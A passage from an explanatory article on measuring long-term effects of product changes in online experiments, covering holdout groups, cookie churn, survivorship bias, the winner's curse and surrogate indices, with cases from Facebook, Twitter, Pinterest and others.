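| Pinterest: notification badges | 7% more daily active users | 2.5% more | Size | Probably after |
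| Pandora: different amounts of advertising | Effects measured at two months | Up to more than twice as large after a year | Size | Ads were already in wide use |
| Facebook: fewer notifications | Less use | More use after a year | Sign | Before |
| YouTube: demotion of tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months | Sign | Probably after |
| Bing: deliberately worse search results | More effort spent refining queries | Fewer return visits | Opposite signs on two measures | Before, in a study of harm |

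Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, for more than a year. The early result overstated the lasting gain by almost three times, but Pinterest would have decided to launch either way. The title of its later account, *How holdout groups drive sustainable growth*, suggests that it had launched the badges and kept a group of users without them.

Pandora, an internet radio service, varied how much advertising listeners heard over 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues' summary of a 2025 paper by Goli and colleagues, listeners who heard more ads spent fewer hours on the service, and some switched to paid subscriptions. If these effects followed the same kind of curve as Google's and were more than twice as large after a year as after two months, they took over two months to reach half their final size. A three-month test would then have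 shown less than two thirds of the final effect.

When an effect on one metric changes size over time, the effect on another metric can change sign. Suppose a radio service plays 5% more ads per hour, and listening falls by 2% at two months and by 5% after a year. If revenue is proportional to the number of ads heard, it is up 2.9% at two months (1.05 × 0.98) but slightly down after a year (1.05 × 0.95). A decision based on revenue would therefore change, even though the effect on listening was negative throughout.

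Goli and colleagues also tested whether Pandora could have learned the long-term effect without a long experiment. They applied several standard methods for estimating cause and effect from ordinary usage data, including methods that follow the same listeners over time and adjust for differences between them. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. For example, people who love the service may listen for more hours and so hear more ads, and a naive comparison would then suggest that ads make people listen more. The experiment avoids this because it randomly assigns how many ads each person gets.

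Facebook's test began with a survey that asked users to rate notifications. The team then sent some users only a few notifications, such as those that a model predicted would get the top rating. These users used Facebook less at first, but the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so it kept the test going for a year. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reports that the loss gradually shrank and then became a gain. The team attributes this to people opening Facebook more often of their own accord because they were interrupted less. That is plausible, but the notifications were also more relevant, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. Facebook learned this before it gave the quieter version to everyone, though the larger volume of notifications was already standard.

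YouTube's figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite through a business book. The figures compare watch time after the demotion with watch time in a holdout group, which suggests that most users already had the new ranking. At three weeks the measured loss was 0.5%, so a strict guardrail, such as a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.3%, would almost certainly have blocked the change.

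In both the Facebook and YouTube cases, a team that launched only the winners of two-week tests would have rejected a good change and probably never learned of the mistake. Companies usually keep monitoring the changes they launch, but few have a reason to keep running a test that appears to have failed. Facebook's team kept its test running because of a hunch.

Bing's experiment is closer to the case of the ranking bug, in which more queries looked like success. Researchers deliberately made search results worse for some users. These users put more work into refining their queries for the same task, but over time they lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often. This supports the inference that Kohavi and colleagues drew from the bug. It does not show that Bing's total number of queries fell below its starting level, which would also depend on how many visits Bing lost.

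### Lost cookies and multiple devices

In the Microsoft paper *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn that flaws in a long test may affect its results more than the change being tested does. They discuss unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias and trends that only appear real.

People delete cookies, and browsers sometimes delete them automatically. A returning user without their old cookie looks new, and the test may assign them to the other group. Microsoft therefore advises using cookie-based identifiers only for short experiments.

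Cookie loss does more damage the longer an experiment runs. If 5% of users lose their cookie each week and the test reassigns them at random between two equal groups, 46% have lost it at least once after 12 weeks. Half of these (23% of all users) are now in a different group from the one they started in. Many people in each group have therefore spent weeks in the other, so the two groups' experiences become more alike and a slow effect looks smaller than it is.

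The test could instead follow only the cookies that existed at the start. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that this introduces a different bias, because users who keep their cookies become less and less representative of all users. Someone who uses a private browsing mode every day, for example, would barely appear in the results.

Many people also have several cookies at once, on a phone and a laptop or in two browsers. Facebook (2016) found that slightly over half of users had more than one cookie in July 2015. It estimated that an advertising test based on cookies needs two to three times as many people as one based on individuals to reach the same statistical power. Facebook had a commercial interest in this result, since it sold advertisers tests that followed the same person across devices, but the underlying problem follows from arithmetic. If a test randomly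 assigns each cookie to one of two equal groups, a person with two cookies has a 50% chance of being in both groups, and a person with four has an 88% chance.

These people are not a random sample either. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure*, a study of ads aimed at people who had already visited an advertiser's website, found that people with both treatment and control cookies were more engaged and spent more. The test therefore measures the effect least accurately for some of the most valuable customers. Requiring people to log in solves much of this problem because the account stays the same when the cookie changes, but it does not help with people who browse without logging in or have more than one account.

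### When users leave one group faster than the other

Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups similar at the start, but they can become different if the change being tested drives people away. The users who remain in the treatment group may then have better metrics than those in the control group because the unhappy ones have left.

Suppose each group starts with 70,000 enthusiasts who spend 60 minutes a day on a service and 30,000 casual users who spend 10. Nobody leaves the control group, so its average stays at 45 minutes. In the treatment group, the change drives away half of the casual users and leads the enthusiasts to cut back to 58 minutes.

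| Calculation after six months | Control | Treatment | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among users who remain | 45.0 minutes | 49.5 minutes | +10% |
| Average among everyone assigned, counting those who left as zero | 45.0 minutes | 42.1 minutes | −6% |

Average time spent among the remaining users rises by 10%, even though every kind of user is spending less time on the service or has left it. To correct for this, a company can include everyone who was in the group at the start when it calculates the average. It can also compare how many people in each group are still active, since any difference is a result of the change.

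This remedy is much harder to apply with cookies. If a cookie stops appearing, the user may have left the service or cleared the browser and returned with a new cookie. Counting all missing cookies as departures exaggerates the losses in both groups, and ignoring them brings back the survivorship problem. If the change makes people more likely to log out or clear their browser, the error differs between the groups and can show an effect where none exists.

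### A product that does not stand still

Another problem with long tests is that companies often keep improving a major new design while testing it, as Sigerson and colleagues note. After a year, the estimate reflects a series of versions and may be a poor guide to the effect of the one the company wants to keep.

A recommendation system can change during an experiment even when nobody edits it, because it learns from users' behaviour. If it learns from both groups, habits that the treatment creates can influence what the control group sees. If the company instead trains a separate version on each group's data, each version learns from less data than it would after a full launch. Either way, the experiment differs from the situation the company wants to predict.

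Gradual changes in an estimate are therefore hard to interpret. An effect that grows from October to December might reflect learning, holiday shopping or an update to another part of the product. A long A/B test alone cannot separate these explanations. Google's post-period and cookie-day groups help because they compare people who see the same page at the same time.

### The cost of waiting

The platform has to maintain both versions for as long as the test runs, and some users have the worse one throughout. Suppose a service has 10 million users and a change would lower six-month retention by 0.5 points. The service would lose about 500 users if it tested the change on 100,000 people, and about 50,000 if it launched the change to everyone. If the change would instead raise retention, a six-month test would delay the improvement for the other 9.9 million users.

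A company can avoid most of this delay by launching after a short test and keeping a small control group on the old version. Pinterest seems to have done this with its badges. Few people then miss out on a good change, but the company learns that a change is harmful only after almost everyone has had it for months. Some of the users who left may not come back when the company reverses the change.

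Companies also have good reasons to stop a test that is going badly. Microsoft ended its MSN mail-button test early because the change was annoying people, so it didn't measure the long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams typically end ordinary experiments with very large effects, whether good or bad. Tests that last for months therefore tend to involve changes with smaller effects, and companies have the least long-term evidence about the changes that hurt users most.

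## Holdout groups that measure many changes together

A platform with thousands of launches cannot run a long experiment on each one. A holdout instead measures their combined effect by comparing users who got everything the company launched in a given period with a small random group who got none of it.

Tests of individual launches can miss their combined effect, even if each test is sound. In the earlier guardrail example, 20 launches each lowered retention by 0.1 points and together took it from 60% to 58%. A test needs about 3.8 million users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point loss. On a service with 10 million users, a 1% holdout contains only 100,000 people, but that is enough to detect the combined loss. The difference in retention between the holdout and everyone else has a standard error of 0.16 points, and the 2-point loss is almost 13 times as large.

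The same arithmetic makes a yearly limit on losses practical. When a company divided a 1-point limit among 50 launches, each test needed about 74 million users per group. Testing the combined effect once, with a non-inferiority margin of 1 point, requires only about 15,000 held-out users if the company compares them with everyone else. This test needs fewer users because the effects of the launches add up, while the random variation between users does not grow with the number of launches.

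### Drawing the group and keeping it clean

Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022) reports that most product teams on Facebook's main app set aside 1–5% of users at the start of each half-year and withhold their own new features from those users. Statsig sells experimentation software, so it has an interest in promoting holdouts, but it also describes their drawbacks frankly.

The precision of the result depends mainly on the size of the smaller group:

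standard error = √(variance × (1/held-out users + 1/comparison users))

With 100,000 held-out users and 9.9 million others, the smallest change in retention that the holdout can detect with 80% power is about 0.44 points. Raising the holdout to 5% lowers this threshold to 0.2 points, but half a million people then have to wait for every improvement. Statsig's *Holdouts* documentation describes comparing the holdout with an equal-sized sample of users who got the features. With 100,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable change rises from 0.44 to about 0.61 points.

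The right size for a holdout can change over time. When Instagram began showing ads, it showed so few that it needed a large holdout to measure their effect. As the ad business grew, the same holdout cost far more. It was also larger than necessary, because the number of users needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. According to Statsig, shrinking the group took months, required changes to several codebases and could have ruined the company's main measurement of what ads do.

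A holdout works only if the held-out users don't get the changes, so all the experiments and launches it covers must use the same unit of assignment. If a company holds out accounts but one of its teams releases a feature by device, some held-out people will get the feature. The old version also has to keep working. If it breaks for 1% of users, few people will complain, and the new features will look better than they are because they are being compared with a faulty product. Statsig recommends checking the holdout about once a month for this reason.

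Some changes don't belong in a holdout. Withholding a bug fix knowingly leaves people with a broken product. Features that people use together, such as collaborative editing, don't work properly if one colleague has them and another does not. Statsig suggests holding out whole organisations for such features.

### Reading the result and releasing the users

Teams usually measure the combined effect of the changes over the last one to four weeks of a holdout. If launches are spread evenly over six months, the average difference over the whole period is only about half the difference at the end, because most of the changes had not yet launched in the early months.

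A six-month holdout combines changes that have been live for different lengths of time, so it does not measure their six-month effects. If launches are evenly spaced, the average change is only about three months old at the end, and one launched in the last two weeks is no older than it would be in an ordinary A/B test. Novelty effects can still inflate the result, and slow harm may not have appeared.

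After reading the result, the team gives the holdout users the new features and draws another group for the next half-year. This keeps the same people from missing out repeatedly and lets engineers delete the old code. But the new holdout group starts with all the previous period's changes. If one of those changes begins to drive people away in its ninth month, the new comparison does not show the loss because both groups have the change.

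The scope of a holdout depends on what the company wants to know. A feature holdout withholds one change, often from about 1% of users, and amounts to a long A/B test with a small control group. A team holdout covers everything one team launches, and Facebook uses the results to set goals and review performance. A company-wide holdout covers the whole product. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports that many platforms keep a group of users who see none of their experiments.

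Team holdouts can add up to a large share of users. If ten teams each independently hold out 5% of users, about 40% of users are missing at least one team's new features.

### Why the wins add up to too much

A team can also measure its work by adding up the gains from its winning tests. This total tends to exceed the holdout's result because selecting winners inflates the estimates, some effects fade, and changes overlap.

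Suppose a company tests 57 changes, each of which truly raises sales by 0.3%. Each test has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, so an estimate must exceed about 0.37% to be significant. About 20 changes clear that threshold, and the company launches them. Their estimates average 0.5%, while the estimates for the other 37 average 0.19%. The average across all 57 is about 0.3%, which is correct, but the company adds up only the estimates for the changes it launched. It claims a total gain of 20 × 0.5% = 10%, when the true total is 20 × 0.3% = 6%.

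This bias is called the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Valuing Winners* that it also occurs within a single test when a company launches the best of several versions. Larger tests reduce it. With four times as many users in each test, the average estimate among the winners would be only 0.32%. Running more tests of the same size does not reduce it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that the bias persists even with infinitely many tests. With 570 tests instead of 57, the claimed and true totals would both be ten times larger.

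A formula gives the average amount that each test, whether it wins or loses, adds to the bias:

excess = s × φ((c − Δ) / s)

Here s is the standard error, c is the threshold for launching, Δ is the true effect and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. In the example, the formula gives 0.07 points per test, or 4 points over all 57 tests, which equals the gap between 10% and 6%.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, proposed a correction at Airbnb that estimates the bias in the total and removes it. Any such correction is difficult because nobody knows the true effects. If the company uses each test's measured effect in place of Δ in the formula, the correction removes on average only about 2.9 of the 4 excess points in this example.

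Another approach uses what the tests have in common. In a discussion of Airbnb's work, the blog post *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner's curse”* recommends a model that treats the true effects of all the changes as draws from one distribution. The Amazon paper *Overcoming the winner's curse* uses a similar idea. If the true effects have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the corrected effect of a change is:

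corrected effect = μ + σ² / (σ² + s²) × (measured effect − μ)

The formula moves the results of noisier tests further towards the average. All the changes in the example have the same true effect, so σ is zero, every estimate becomes 0.3%, and the total is the correct 6%. The Amazon paper proves that the method removes the bias if the company uses the correct distribution of true effects. A company that estimates μ from an unusually successful year will still overestimate its gains.

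Even a perfect correction for selection leaves the other two problems. A sum based on early results would have included the part of the gain from Pinterest's badges that later disappeared. A sum can also include the same gain twice when changes overlap. If a reminder email and a phone notification each bring back the same lapsed customer, both tests include the sale, but the company makes it only once.

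The table continues the example with invented figures for fading and overlap.

| Step | Change in sales |
|---|---|
| Sum of the 20 winning estimates | +10.0% |
| Noise that selection added | −4.0 points |
| A fifth of the true effect fades | −1.2 points |
| An eighth of what remains overlaps | −0.6 points |
| Holdout result | +4.2% |

The holdout's estimate reflects all three corrections, so no one has to model them. Selection does not inflate the estimate either, provided the company did not use the holdout's data to choose the changes.

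The holdout can also show a larger gain than the tests did. Facebook tested an invitation for people watching a game stream to join the streamer's community, and after four weeks the company's main business metrics had not moved. The team launched the feature anyway, with a small holdout. Statsig reports that four months later the feature showed a "double digit increase in topline metrics", and explains that communities take time to form. Statsig does not say which metrics rose or how uncertain the estimate was.

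### Facebook's minimal integrity holdout

Facebook's ranking system uses quality terms to push down material such as clickbait. In its best-known holdout, the "minimal integrity holdout", the company randomly assigned a group of users to a ranking with fewer of these terms than most users had. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active on most metrics after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them), but less active overall after two years. Disabling the terms for clickbait and "adsfarm", presumably sites that exist mainly to show ads, had the biggest impact.

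A company that judged the quality terms by one month's activity would therefore have considered them slightly harmful and might have removed them.

Cunningham and colleagues' evidence for the reversal comes from a 2019 internal Facebook document, which gives the one-month result, and a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, which gives the two-year result. The internal document is probably the "Deep Dive On Minimal Integrity Holdout", which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* among the files that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed and Gizmodo published. An internal report on a randomised group is good evidence for the early gain, but the evidence for the later loss comes from Horwitz's account. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Sigerson and colleagues, who repeat the finding, give the size of that loss, its confidence interval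 or the number of users in the group.

It is also unclear when the effect changed sign. If that happened after six months, a team holdout on Facebook's usual schedule would have ended while the weaker protections still looked better. Facebook may also have changed its quality terms during the two years. If so, the later result partly reflects protections that did not exist at the start, and the effect might not have reversed under the original terms.

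The case supports keeping the quality terms, but the holdout did not stop a harmful launch. Most users already had the protections, and the people in the holdout had a worse experience without them while the platform measured their effect.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also uses the phrase "integrity holdout" for a different design. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. That method samples posts, whereas the minimal integrity holdout sampled users.

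### Twitter's chronological feed

In 2016 Twitter began to rank posts by predicted relevance instead of showing the newest first, but it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that this group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Researchers used the group to study the reach of political posts and found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they examined, an effect that the standard metrics for launching a new feed would not have shown.

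Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, used data from November 2021 to compare how often the two groups saw posts that were abusive but did not break Twitter's rules. Cunningham and colleagues report that people with the chronological feed had about 38% fewer impressions a day and about an 8% higher rate of marginally abusive ones. Their total exposure to abuse was still lower. For example, if a person with the ranked feed sees 1,000 posts, 10 of them abusive, a comparable person with the chronological feed sees 620, about 6.7 of them abusive. The ranked feed would therefore do better on a guardrail that measured the rate of abusive posts but worse on one that measured the total.

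Other platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop kept long-term holdout groups on chronological feeds. Users in these groups spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to stay, and these effects lasted for months or years. But the comparisons do not isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds also use quality terms and many other signals, and the "chronological" feeds usually filter out some low-quality posts. People in the holdout also see posts by authors who have adapted to the ranked feed, and the comparison cannot remove this spillover.

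The 38% drop in impressions could mean that people were less satisfied or that they found what they wanted sooner. In 2018, Facebook surveyed users in a ranking holdout of its own to learn more than it could from their activity.

### Facebook without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random group of users who see almost no ads. It assigns people to the group when they sign up, so they have never seen the usual number of ads. By 2022 the group made up 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say Facebook keeps the group to check that its systems work as expected. Statsig adds that the group lets the company measure how much ads reduce engagement and find bugs that only ads cause.

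In the week before Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed users, the people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who did not. Time is a poor guide to how much they valued the service, because an ad may send someone to another website. The survey therefore measured value directly, by offering each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. It ran in March and April 2022 and covered 53,166 users in 13 countries, 39,717 with ads and 13,449 without. Each choice had a 2% chance of being carried out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

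The researchers then estimated the amount at which half of the users would accept. This was $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from $3.06 lower to $1.25 higher for people who saw ads, so the study found no significant effect of ads on how much users valued Facebook.

This rules out a large loss for the typical user in these countries, but not a small one. The study had 80% power to detect a difference of $3.18, or 10% of the value, and only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of $1. A $1 loss would come to $100 million a month for every 100 million users.

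The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days, so it would have missed anyone whom ads had driven away. Long experiments have the same survivorship problem, and it could matter more after up to nine years than in a three-month test. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and a fifth did during the research, which is another reason to want an independent check.

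In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that did not rely on Meta to assign the users. They recruited 1,810 Facebook users in the United States to install a browser extension. After a six-week baseline period, the extension hid most ads for 413 of them, while another 414 served as controls. Ads fell by 82% as a share of the content that the group with hidden ads saw, but the group's active time rose by only 6% in the next six weeks. The small effect on overall engagement stayed stable over about 19 weeks, and the value these users placed on Facebook did not change detectably.

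Both studies suggest that ads reduce time on Facebook more clearly than they reduce its value to the people who stay. In the Facebook holdout, people without ads spent about 10% more time on the service than people with them, compared with the 6% gain from hiding most ads with the extension. The difference could come from the length of exposure or from the extension working only in a desktop browser. The newer study gives weaker evidence on value because it had far fewer participants. Its participants were also recruited through Facebook ads, so the sample may have contained unusually few people who dislike or ignore ads.

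### When the total is bad

A holdout that shows a loss doesn't identify the change that caused it. Suppose retention is 2 points lower among users who got a team's 20 launches. The team can run a backtest, which removes one launch from a small random group and compares that group with everyone else. If one launch caused the whole loss, a backtest of that launch with about 9,400 users in each group has an 80% chance of detecting it. If each launch caused 0.1 points of the loss, every backtest needs 3.8 million users per group for the same chance. The team used a holdout because effects this small are hard to measure one at a time, so it may have to undo the launches in batches or accept the loss.

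A good total can hide a bad change for the same reason. If 19 launches raise retention by 0.1 points each and the twentieth lowers it by 1 point, the holdout shows a gain of 0.9 points. The team might be satisfied with that result and never look for the launch that cancelled more than half of the gains from the other 19.

Small services have a more basic problem because a 1% holdout contains too few people to measure retention precisely. If a service has 1 million users, its holdout contains 10,000 people, and the confidence interval for retention extends almost one percentage point in each direction. An estimated loss of 0.9 points would not be statistically significant. Holding out 10% of users would narrow the interval, but it would also delay every improvement for 100,000 people and risk more complaints from customers who lack an advertised feature.

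Long holdouts also become harder to interpret as the product changes. Twitter's 2021 comparison measured that year's ranking system against a chronological feed, so it could not show whether the original decision in 2016 had been right. Engineers have to test new code against both versions throughout the holdout, and if the old version degrades, every later launch looks more successful. A team whose performance review depends on the holdout has little incentive to look for that fault.

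The result also comes only after launch. On the service with 10 million users, a 2-point fall in retention means that about 200,000 people who would otherwise have stayed have already left.

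## The surrogate index: predicting a long-term effect from short-term outcomes

Long experiments and holdouts make a company wait months for the outcome it cares about. A surrogate index estimates the long-term effect as soon as a short test ends. The company uses older data to work out how short-term outcomes (the surrogates) relate to the long-term one, then uses that relationship to predict the long-term outcome for the users in the test.

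### The idea's origin in medicine

Finding out how long cancer patients live can take years, so researchers often judge a drug by a surrogate, such as whether it shrinks tumours. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is valid. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, those who got the treatment and those who did not must have the same survival prospects. If a drug shortens lives in some way that tumour size does not reflect, tumour size fails the criterion.

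A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still mislead about a treatment's effect on that outcome. Doctors once treated irregular heartbeats (ventricular arrhythmias) as a surrogate for cardiac death because the two tend to go together. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that a drug was approved because it reduced these arrhythmias, and that later trials found it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. The best-known trial of this kind, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), compared heart-rhythm drugs with a placebo. The drugs reduced arrhythmias but evidently harmed patients in another way.

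### How the index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extend Prentice's idea to several surrogates at once and add a second set of data. For a service that wants to predict six-month retention, the method has four steps:

1. Take an older sample of users whose early behaviour and six-month retention the company already knows.
2. Fit a model that predicts retention from the early behaviour and from characteristics that users had beforehand, such as their country.
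3. Apply the model to every user in the new test, using their behaviour during the test.
4. Average the predictions in each group and subtract.

Let Y be the long-term outcome, S the surrogates and X the earlier characteristics. The index is the average outcome of users in the older sample who had the same S and X:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated in the older sample

estimated long-term effect = average index in treatment − average index in control

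With a linear model, analysts predict the long-term effect by multiplying the change's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight in the model and adding the results. Suppose each extra weekly session adds 2 percentage points to predicted six-month retention, and a change adds 0.1 weekly sessions per user. The predicted gain is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 percentage points, or 20,000 more users retained after six months on a service with 10 million users.

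The index can also seem far more precise than a direct measurement of the outcome. With 100,000 users per group and a standard deviation of three sessions per week, the predicted gain has a standard error of 0.03 points. Measuring retention directly after six months would give a standard error of 0.22 points at a retention rate of 60%.

### What has to be true

The estimate equals the real long-term effect if three assumptions hold. Below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among users with the same". W is the group a user is in, and P is the sample the user belongs to, either the test or the older one. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes the user would have with and without the change, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding surrogates.

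- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, within the test. The groups must not differ in ways that affect their outcomes, apart from the change. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, within the test. This is Prentice's criterion. If two similar users behave identically during the test, the one with the change must be just as likely to stay as the one without it.
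- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early behaviour must lead to the same retention in the test as in the older sample. The older sample must also include the kinds of behaviour that appear in the test, or the model has nothing to base its predictions on.

Surrogacy and comparability together allow the company to fill in the missing outcomes:

E[Y | S, X, W, test] = E[Y | S, X, test] = E[Y | S, X, older sample]

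Surrogacy implies the first equality, so the same prediction applies to both groups. Comparability implies the second, so the prediction can be estimated from old data. Unconfoundedness then makes the difference between the groups' average predictions a causal effect.

The company cannot test these assumptions with the two samples alone, because neither sample contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. It can partly check them by predicting an effect it has already measured. For example, it can use the first week of a test to predict the effect in the fourth week and compare the prediction with the measured effect. This check cannot detect harm that appears only after the fourth week.

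Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. In older data from informative ads, people who clicked were more likely to buy. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks would overestimate purchases. Adding the time people spend on the advertiser's website would reduce the error, since people who click on clickbait tend to leave quickly.

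### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial from the late 1980s whose long-term results they already knew. The trial evaluated GAIN, a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people got access to the programme and 1,040 served as controls. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

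The researchers then hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them. Their older sample contained 13,725 people from GAIN trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had been in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of data | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
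|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the true effect. Averaging the effect observed up to then gave almost twice the true figure, because the programme's benefit faded later. The index did similarly well on earnings: it predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, and the actual gain was $249.

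The index's success depended on using enough data. With three quarters of data it was a third too low, and someone in Riverside at the time would not have known that three quarters were too few and six were enough. Athey and colleagues could check because they had the final results. Among people with the same first-quarter record, those in the programme later had employment 5.2 points higher than the controls, so one quarter of data clearly did not satisfy the surrogacy assumption. Among people with the same six-quarter record, the gap was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

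The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters of data. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap three standard errors from zero. The index's estimate may still have been accurate, because if every prediction is 1.1 points too high, the treatment and control averages rise equally and the difference between them doesn't change. The estimate goes wrong when the surrogates predict the long-term outcome differently in the two samples, such as when an early job leads to steady work in one county but not in another.

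### How wrong the index could be

Athey and colleagues also calculate how far the true effect could be from the index if an assumption fails. For employment in Riverside, using six quarters of data, the effect could lie between −18.6 and +12.4 points without surrogacy, and between −7.6 and +19.4 points without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so if either assumption is in doubt, the early data cannot show whether the programme helped.

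A company can narrow the range if it is willing to set a limit, c, on how much of the change's effect bypasses the surrogates. If comparability holds, the true effect then lies within:

index estimate ± c × E[ ρ(S,X)(1 − ρ(S,X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

Here ρ(S,X) is the probability that a user with a given S and X is in the treatment group, and ρ(X) is the same probability given X alone, which is 0.5 in an evenly split test. If the surrogates almost perfectly predict who had the change, the expectation is close to zero and so is the possible error. Most product changes alter behaviour too little for that. When a change adds 0.1 sessions, a user's session count is almost no help in predicting which group they are in, and the expectation is very close to 1. The range is then the index estimate plus or minus c, and the company has to get c from a source other than the test.

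An error in comparability does less damage in such a test. If a session is worth 1 point of retention instead of the assumed 2, the predicted gain is 0.2 points when it should be 0.1, but it still has the right sign.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the extra 0.1 sessions come from sending more notifications. The notifications also annoy some users, who decide to leave but keep opening the app for now. If this lowers six-month retention by 0.5 points, the true effect is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 points. The index still predicts a gain of 0.2 points because it includes only sessions. For a service with 10 million users, that means a predicted gain of 20,000 retained users when the actual result is a loss of 30,000.

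This is an example of the surrogate paradox, a term from a 2007 paper by the statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia. It occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. It also happened with the heart-rhythm drugs, and it could have happened with Bing's ranking bug if people who search more usually stay longer. An index based on queries would then have predicted that worse search results would improve retention.

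*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 for judging the risk that a surrogate misleads. The first is whether the treatment can do harm through a route other than the surrogate. The second is whether something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and the third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the people whose outcome depends on it.

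The notifications caused harm through a path that the surrogate index did not measure. The remedy is to measure that path, for example by including in the index the share of users who turn notifications off.

Confounding arises when something else, such as enthusiasm for the service, drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose a user's sessions equal their enthusiasm, plus one if they get the change being tested, and their long-term value to the company equals three times their enthusiasm minus their sessions. In the older data nobody has the change, so value is always twice the number of sessions, and the index predicts that an extra session will add 2 to value. But the change adds a session without adding any enthusiasm, so it lowers value by 1. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) uses a similar example to show that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment affects the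 outcome only through the surrogate.

The index can still mislead when the treatment improves the surrogate for people whose outcome does not depend on it. Suppose 90% of users would stay regardless of how often they visit. For the other 10%, each weekly session adds 20 points of retention, so the average effect of a session is still 2 points. A change adds 0.2 sessions per user in the first group and removes 0.8 per user in the second, raising the overall average by 0.1. The index again predicts a gain of 0.2 points, but retention falls by 1.6 points. If the company can tell the two groups apart before the test, it can avoid this mistake by estimating the effect of a session separately for each.

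The paradox cannot occur if all of the following hold, where U stands for everything that influences both the surrogate and the outcome:

- Among users with the same S and U, the change does not make the outcome worse.
- Among users with the same U and in the same group, a higher S does not go with a worse outcome.
- For every value of U, the change makes high values of S at least as likely as before.

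These conditions guarantee only that the change does not make the average outcome worse, so the index may still be far off. They are also hard to verify, because U includes things the company does not observe, such as enthusiasm and annoyance. A team has to use what it knows about the product to judge whether the conditions hold.

### Changes that never end

A training course ends, and its later effects come from what people gained during it, but a product change usually stays in place. If a company adds more ads, people keep seeing them long after the test ends, and a measurement from the first two weeks cannot include the effects of those later ads.

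*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows that a surrogate index predicts what would happen if users had the change during the test and then went back to the old product, not what would happen if they kept the change. This is because everyone in the older sample used to build the index had the old product.

The error can be large. Suppose that each week 2% of a service's active users lapse and 10% of its lapsed users return, which keeps 83.3% of users active. A change raises the weekly lapse rate to 2.4% for as long as it stays in place. After two weeks, the active share is 0.6 percentage points lower in the treatment group. In the older data, a gap like this almost disappears within six months, because lapsed users return and active users lapse at the normal rate. An index based on whether users are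 active after two weeks therefore predicts a loss of only 0.03 points by week 26. The actual loss is 2.6 points, because the lapse rate stays higher while the change is in place.

#### Markov models

Tran and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, instead use the test itself to learn how users move from one state to the next. In the example there are two states, active and lapsed, and the treatment group follows this rule:

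share active next week = 0.976 × share active now + 0.10 × share lapsed now

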